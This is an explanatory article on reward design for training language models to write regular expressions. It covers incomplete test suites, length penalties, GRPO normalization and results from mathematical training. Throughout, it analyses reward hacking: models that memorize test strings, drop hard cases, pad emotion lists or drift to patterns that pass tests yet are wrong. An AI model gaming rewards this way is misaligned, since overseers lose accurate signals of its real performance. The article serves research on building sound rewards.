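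Bastani and colleagues had faced the same difficulty with L-Star. They could not compare its proposals with the true format, so they accepted a proposal if 50 random strings revealed no error. In most runs, at most two of these checks found a counterexample, and L-Star failed on three of the four formats. By the formula above, 50 strings without an error rule out only values of q above about 6% at the 95% level.

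#### Rewards from incomplete tests

Test sets used to train language models have similar gaps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public collections of programming tasks, in which the tests for 25 to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. The same wrong program passes every time, so the error doesn't average out as random noise would.

Zhang tested how this affects training, using short Python tasks instead of regexes. Two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same 250 tasks. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds, and each run lasted 400 steps.

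Zhang reports in one place that 8.82% of the answers rewarded by the original tests failed the larger set, but other figures in the paper imply 15% or more. These failures were concentrated in tasks that Zhang had flagged as weakly tested, where they made up 45.9% of rewarded answers, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

The larger test set also contained errors. Zhang examined all 2,821 answers on which the two sets disagreed in this way and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. Many of the others failed because a generated test was faulty. For example, some tests rejected correct code or used an input the task didn't allow.

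Better tests barely improved the trained model. On tasks outside the training set, the copy trained with more tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The share of rewarded answers that were wrong did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. In the train experiment by Helff and colleagues, by contrast, listing the labels passed every task, and the shortcut gap widened as training went on. Zhang's tests had no shortcut that worked on every task, only scattered gaps that let particular wrong programs pass. A regex checker without held-out strings is closer to the train tasks, because a memorized list always passes it.

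Zhang found the tasks with weak tests before training by sampling 16 answers per task from the untrained model and checking which passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The results predicted where wrong rewards would occur, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A designer of regex tasks could sample proposed patterns in the same way and write extra near-miss strings for the tasks where wrong patterns pass.

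## Combining correctness and simplicity in a training reward

A training reward is a single number, so a designer who wants patterns that are both correct and simple has to combine the two. The designer can subtract a length penalty from the test score, or apply the penalty only to patterns that pass. A third option is to set a maximum length and ignore differences below it. A fourth is to keep correctness and length as separate objectives.

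Norvig's multiples of three are a useful test case because a short accidental pattern, the correct rule and a list of the strings to match all pass. The table adds two patterns that fail. Removing the last fragment, `003`, from the accidental pattern makes it four characters shorter, and it then misses only 000000003. A single dot matches all 42 test strings when a match anywhere in the string counts, so it gets half of them wrong.

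| Pattern | Characters | Correct, of 42 | Weighted sum, λ = 0.001 | Weighted sum, λ = 0.01 | Pass first | Cap of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of the 21 multiples | 211 | 42 | 0.79 | −1.11 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Rule from the automaton | 107 | 42 | 0.89 | −0.07 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Accidental pattern | 44 | 42 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Accidental pattern without `003` | 40 | 41 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
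| `.` | 1 | 21 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum is the share of strings a pattern classifies correctly, minus λ for each character in the pattern. "Pass first" gives 0 to a pattern that misclassifies any string and 1 minus 0.001 per character to the rest. The cap gives 1 to every passing pattern of at most 120 characters. The rule ties with the accidental pattern under the cap and scores lower than it under the other two rewards.

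### When a weighted sum drops examples

With n test strings, each one is worth 1/n of the reward. Listing a string of m characters takes m + 1 characters, including the "or" sign. Dropping it from the list therefore raises the reward when

λ(m + 1) > 1/n.

Dropping a nine-digit multiple raises the score when λ is above 1/420, or about 0.0024. Nearly all the multiples have nine digits, so above that threshold the score rises by dropping almost all of them. The fragment `003` takes only four characters with its "or" sign, so it is worth keeping until λ reaches 1/168, or about 0.006. At λ = 0.01, the trimmed pattern therefore scores higher than the one that passes.

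The same calculation applies to parts of a correct rule. If a part takes c characters and k of the n test strings depend on it, leaving it out raises the reward when λc > k/n. The 73-character rule for IPv4 addresses is 60 characters longer than `(\d+\.){3}\d+`, which doesn't check that each number is at most 255. With 100 test strings and λ = 0.001, including the range check raises the reward only if more than six of the strings depend on it.

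A larger test set makes the problem worse unless the designer lowers λ in proportion, because each string then counts for less. To rule out such trades, the designer must keep λ times the largest possible reduction in length below 1/n, which for the patterns in the table means a λ below about 0.00011. The weighted sum then ranks every passing pattern above every failing one, and shorter passing patterns above longer ones.

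The online game Regex Golf scores its puzzles with a weighted sum. In the first puzzle, a player gets ten points for each target word matched and loses one point for each character in the pattern. The pattern `foo` matches all 21 target words and scores 210 − 3 = 207. A single dot would score 209 if wrong matches carried no penalty, so a rule like this also needs to deduct points for them.

At ten points per string, listing a string raises the score only if it has eight characters or fewer, and listing a nine-digit number leaves the score unchanged. If we apply the same rates to the multiples of three, the accidental pattern scores 166, the rule 103 and the anchored list −1. This scoring suits a game whose aim is to find the shortest pattern, but as a training reward it would favour the accidental pattern over the rule.

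### Penalizing only the patterns that pass

Under pass first, a model can't raise its reward by writing a simpler regex that gets an example wrong. Lacombe and colleagues use this design for the regex task in their 2025 training environment.

If failing patterns get partial credit, fixing the last error can lower the reward. Suppose a failing pattern scores the share of strings it gets right, with no length penalty, while a passing pattern scores 1 minus 0.001 per character. The accidental pattern then scores 0.956, but it would score 0.976 without `003`. The designer can prevent this by keeping the largest possible deduction below 1/n, where n is the number of strings. Giving failing patterns zero reward also works, but then the model gets no guidance on problems where none of its attempts pass.

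Multiplying the two scores has a similar effect to requiring a pass first, since a correctness score of zero stays zero at any length. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) takes this approach in training a model to name the emotions in a video. The model had learned to list many emotion words, because extra words raised the chance of a match and synonyms were not penalized. *AffectGPT-RL* therefore multiplies the accuracy score by a penalty based on the word counts of the model's answer and the reference answer. A length penalty was reasonable because the final answer itself was too long, as it is when a regular expression lists the test strings.

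For regexes, pass first is the strict length penalty from earlier sections, so it still ranks the accidental pattern above the rule.

### No reward for brevity below a cap

A cap removes the incentive to replace a correct rule with something shorter. It also doesn't favor the rule over other passing patterns, so the outcome depends on which ones the model tends to generate. A model that can already write a regex that tests divisibility by three might keep using it, whereas the other designs would train it to switch to a shorter one.

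A cap between 107 and 210 characters excludes the list but still allows the rule, and the designer may not know how long the rule is. The cap also works only if there are enough test strings to make the list longer than the cap. An anchored list of eleven nine-digit numbers has 113 characters, so a cap of 120 allows it.

Developers often increase the length penalty gradually. In *MAGE* (2026), which trains language agents to play games, the penalty is zero up to half the maximum length and then rises steadily to 1, while a win earns a reward of 10. *Magistral* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose penalty starts only near the hard limit on its output. Both penalties apply to the model's whole response, but a designer could use the same formulas for the length of a regular expression.

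Another variant penalizes answers that are too short as well as those that are too long. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) allows a range of lengths around that of a reference answer, and deducts more for falling short of the range than for exceeding it. If the reference were the 107-character rule and the range ran from half to one and a half times its length, the 44-character accidental pattern would be short enough to incur a penalty. But this method requires a reference pattern, and a designer who has one can directly compare the strings it accepts with those the candidate accepts.

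### Keeping the objectives apart

Some search methods need only a ranking of the candidates, so they can keep several scores separate instead of adding them up. One pattern *dominates* another if it is better on at least one score and no worse on the rest. The patterns that no other pattern dominates form the *Pareto frontier*.

If we score only correctness and length, the frontier in our example consists of the accidental pattern, its trimmed version and the dot. The rule isn't on it, because the accidental pattern is shorter and equally correct on the test strings. Keeping the objectives separate doesn't help the rule unless one of them measures something other than correctness and length. A generality score that favored accepting fewer strings would put the rule on the frontier, since the rule accepts a third of all nine-digit strings and the accidental pattern accepts about 45%. The list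 would also be on the frontier because it accepts the fewest, so someone would still have to choose between the list, the rule and the other patterns there.

*Inference of Regular Expressions for Text Extraction from Examples* (Bartoli, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2016) describes a regex synthesizer that works this way. Its patterns are meant to extract every phone number, date or similar item from a longer text. The synthesizer uses genetic programming, which improves a population of candidates over many generations. Each generation adds 500 new patterns to the existing 500, mostly by swapping parts between pairs of patterns, and keeps the best 500.

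Each pattern gets three scores:

- *Precision* is the share of the extracted items that are correct.
- *Character accuracy* is the average of two shares: the wanted characters that the pattern extracts and the unwanted characters that it leaves alone.
- *Length* counts against a pattern. Its purpose is to prevent *bloat*, the tendency of evolved programs to grow without performing better.

The system ranks the patterns on the Pareto frontier first, then those that only frontier patterns dominate, and so on. Within each level, it compares precision, then character accuracy, then length. If we apply this ranking to the table and measure performance only by the share of correct strings, the dot ranks above the correct rule. That does little harm in a large population, where a poor short pattern can supply useful parts, but the ranking would be a bad training reward.

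The system runs 32 searches, then picks the pattern with the best *F-measure*, regardless of length. The F-measure combines precision with recall (the share of wanted items that the pattern finds). The system computes it on all the examples the user supplied, about half of which the searches never used.

The system also avoids lists in other ways. Its first patterns are already partly general; for example, it turns the date 07-02-2011 into `\d++-\d++-\d++`, where `++` is a variant of `+`. The search can't use "or" within a pattern. Instead, in half of the runs, the system looks for one pattern with perfect precision, sets aside the examples it covers and repeats the search on the rest, then joins the resulting patterns with "or".

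#### How the system performed

Bartoli and colleagues tested the system on 20 extraction tasks. With 100 examples, its F-measure on unseen text was above 85% for 16 of them.

The worst result was for phone numbers in emails. With 24 examples, the chosen patterns found 92.6% of the numbers, but only 37.1% of what they extracted was correct. With 100 examples, precision fell to 22.7%. In both cases the patterns were too general, yet their F-measure on the examples themselves was about 98% or higher. The researchers found that the examples contained no text that looked like a phone number but wasn't one. Given one of the same sets of 24 examples, experienced programmers averaged 91.0% and the system scored 34.6%, presumably because the programmers knew what phone numbers look like.

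In another experiment, Bartoli and colleagues replaced precision and character accuracy with the F-measure, the quantity they wanted to maximize. The result for web addresses starting with "http" fell from 94.8% to 14.8%. The F-measure gives no credit for extracting most of an item, so the search can't build on small improvements. This is a reason to give partial credit in a training reward too. Bartoli and colleagues didn't test a version without the length score, so the results don't show how much that score contributed.

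### Why a tiny penalty can have a large effect

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and GRPO calculates an *advantage* for each one by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

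Suppose every answer in the group passes. Let ℓᵢ be the length of answer i, and let ℓ̄ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the lengths.

1. The reward is rᵢ = 1 − λℓᵢ, so the mean reward is 1 − λℓ̄.
2. The difference from the mean is λ(ℓ̄ − ℓᵢ), and the standard deviation of the rewards is λσ.
3. Dividing one by the other gives the advantage, Aᵢ = (ℓ̄ − ℓᵢ)/σ.

The weight λ has cancelled. If three of four passing answers are the 107-character rule and one is the accidental pattern, the rule gets an advantage of −0.58 and the accidental pattern +1.73. This is true whether λ is 0.01 or 0.0001. (Most implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, so the effect would fade for an extremely small λ.)

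When a group contains only two different lengths, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels the size of the saving. Shortening `\d{2}` to `\d\d` saves one character and leaves the language unchanged, but it would produce the same advantages as a larger saving in an otherwise identical group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers per group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference in reward.

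Without a length term, a group in which every answer passes has no effect on the model. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that under pass/fail rewards the size of the update is exactly the group's standard deviation, which is zero when the answers all pass or all fail. Adding even a tiny length penalty makes an all-passing group produce a full-strength update towards the shortest passing pattern.

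In groups with both passing and failing answers, the pass/fail verdicts account for most of the standard deviation, so a small λ has a small effect. The penalty's overall effect grows as the model improves, because more groups contain only passing answers. If each answer passes independently with probability 90%, all 16 answers in a group pass 19% of the time, compared with 85% of the time if the probability is 99%.

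### Length penalties in mathematical training

The best evidence on length penalties under GRPO comes from mathematics, where developers want models to write less reasoning before they answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, 2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with several length rewards, for 1,200 steps and with groups of 16 answers. They derive the same cancellation for groups where every answer is wrong, and argue that it also applies among correct answers.

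| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Weighted sum, all answers penalized | 68.0% | 561 |
| Bonus for short correct answers, run 1 | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Bonus for short correct answers, run 2 | 59.6% | 591 |
| Adaptive version of the bonus | 88.4% | 2,134 |

The weighted sum shortened the reasoning so much that accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers, the equivalent of pass first, worked in one run and failed in the other. The adaptive version lowers the weight on brevity whenever accuracy drops by two percentage points or more. It measures length against the model's own recent correct answers.

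Lee, Lee and colleagues also report that penalties with a threshold stayed stable, which gives some support for a cap. This result fits the derivation, because answers on the same side of a threshold get the same reward even if their lengths differ slightly.

Other parts of their argument are weaker. They claim that the advantage grows without limit as the lengths in a group become more alike, but it is always 1 or −1 in a group of two and can't exceed about 3.9 in a group of 16. They blame the failures mainly on penalizing long wrong answers, because a weight of only 0.01 on those answers led to a collapse. But the formula they print for that penalty deducts most from short wrong answers, and one of the two runs without the penalty also collapsed.

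### Ways to keep the penalty in proportion

The simplest remedy is to skip dividing by the standard deviation. At λ = 0.001, the advantages in the group of four are then −0.016 for the rule and +0.047 for the accidental pattern, and a smaller λ brings both closer to zero. This slows the drift towards the accidental pattern but doesn't stop it, because nothing in the reward favors the rule.

*GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward separately within the group before adding them, then rescales the totals across the whole batch. A designer can weight the length term after the first normalization, so that the weight no longer cancels, but too large a weight can favor a pattern that fails. In a group with two copies of the rule, one of the accidental pattern and one of the dot, equal weights for correctness and brevity give the dot −0.31 and the rule −0.36 before the final rescaling, so the dot scores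 higher even though it fails. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the rule gets +0.48 and the dot −1.59.

Several methods aim to keep long correct answers from getting a negative advantage. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with six answers, three of them correct. A length penalty lowers the rewards of the three correct answers to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The advantage of the longest correct answer falls from 1 to −0.17, so training makes that answer less likely even though it is correct. DRPO weakens the learning signal for long correct answers but never makes it negative.

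Wrong answers add to the problem when the length penalty applies only to correct ones. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) shows that wrong answers lower the average length used for comparison, because their length counts as zero. If half the answers fail and the passing patterns average 107 characters, GRPO compares each passing pattern with a baseline of 53.5 characters.

A designer can also choose λ so that passing answers keep a positive advantage. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) uses this idea to calibrate the weight for a typical good answer, but acknowledges that it can fail when every answer gets full marks. *SmartThinker* (2026) instead recalculates the upper limit for each group. For a penalty proportional to pattern length, the limit is

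λ ≤ (share of failing answers) / (longest passing length − mean length),

where failing answers count as zero in the mean. With two copies of the rule, one accidental pattern and one failing answer, λ can be at most 0.25/(107 − 64.5), or about 0.006. When every answer passes, the limit is zero and the length penalty disappears, which removes the push described above. In mixed groups, however, the accidental pattern still gets a larger advantage than the rule.

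### Regex rewards remain untested

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on regexes with a length term in the reward. The closest work is an environment by Lacombe and colleagues, whose regex task scores both correctness and conciseness. In March 2026 they wrote that they had no reinforcement learning results because a meaningful study would need far more computing power. In a later version, released in August, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler tested supervised training instead.

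That release also includes an audit of other collections of training tasks. In Reasoning Gym, one of these collections, 13 of 105 tasks had serious defects, and one scorer gave full marks to any non-empty answer. Adding a length penalty to such a scorer under GRPO would be especially harmful, because every non-empty answer would pass and the model would learn only to write as little as possible.

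The results from mathematics may not carry over to regexes, because those penalties apply to the length of the reasoning, whereas a regex penalty would apply only to the length of the final pattern. A model could think at length and still give a short answer. But a failure would be harder to notice, because a model that switches from the correct rule to the accidental pattern still passes all 42 tests and gets a higher reward. In mathematics, a model that cuts its reasoning too far starts giving wrong answers, and its measured accuracy drops.
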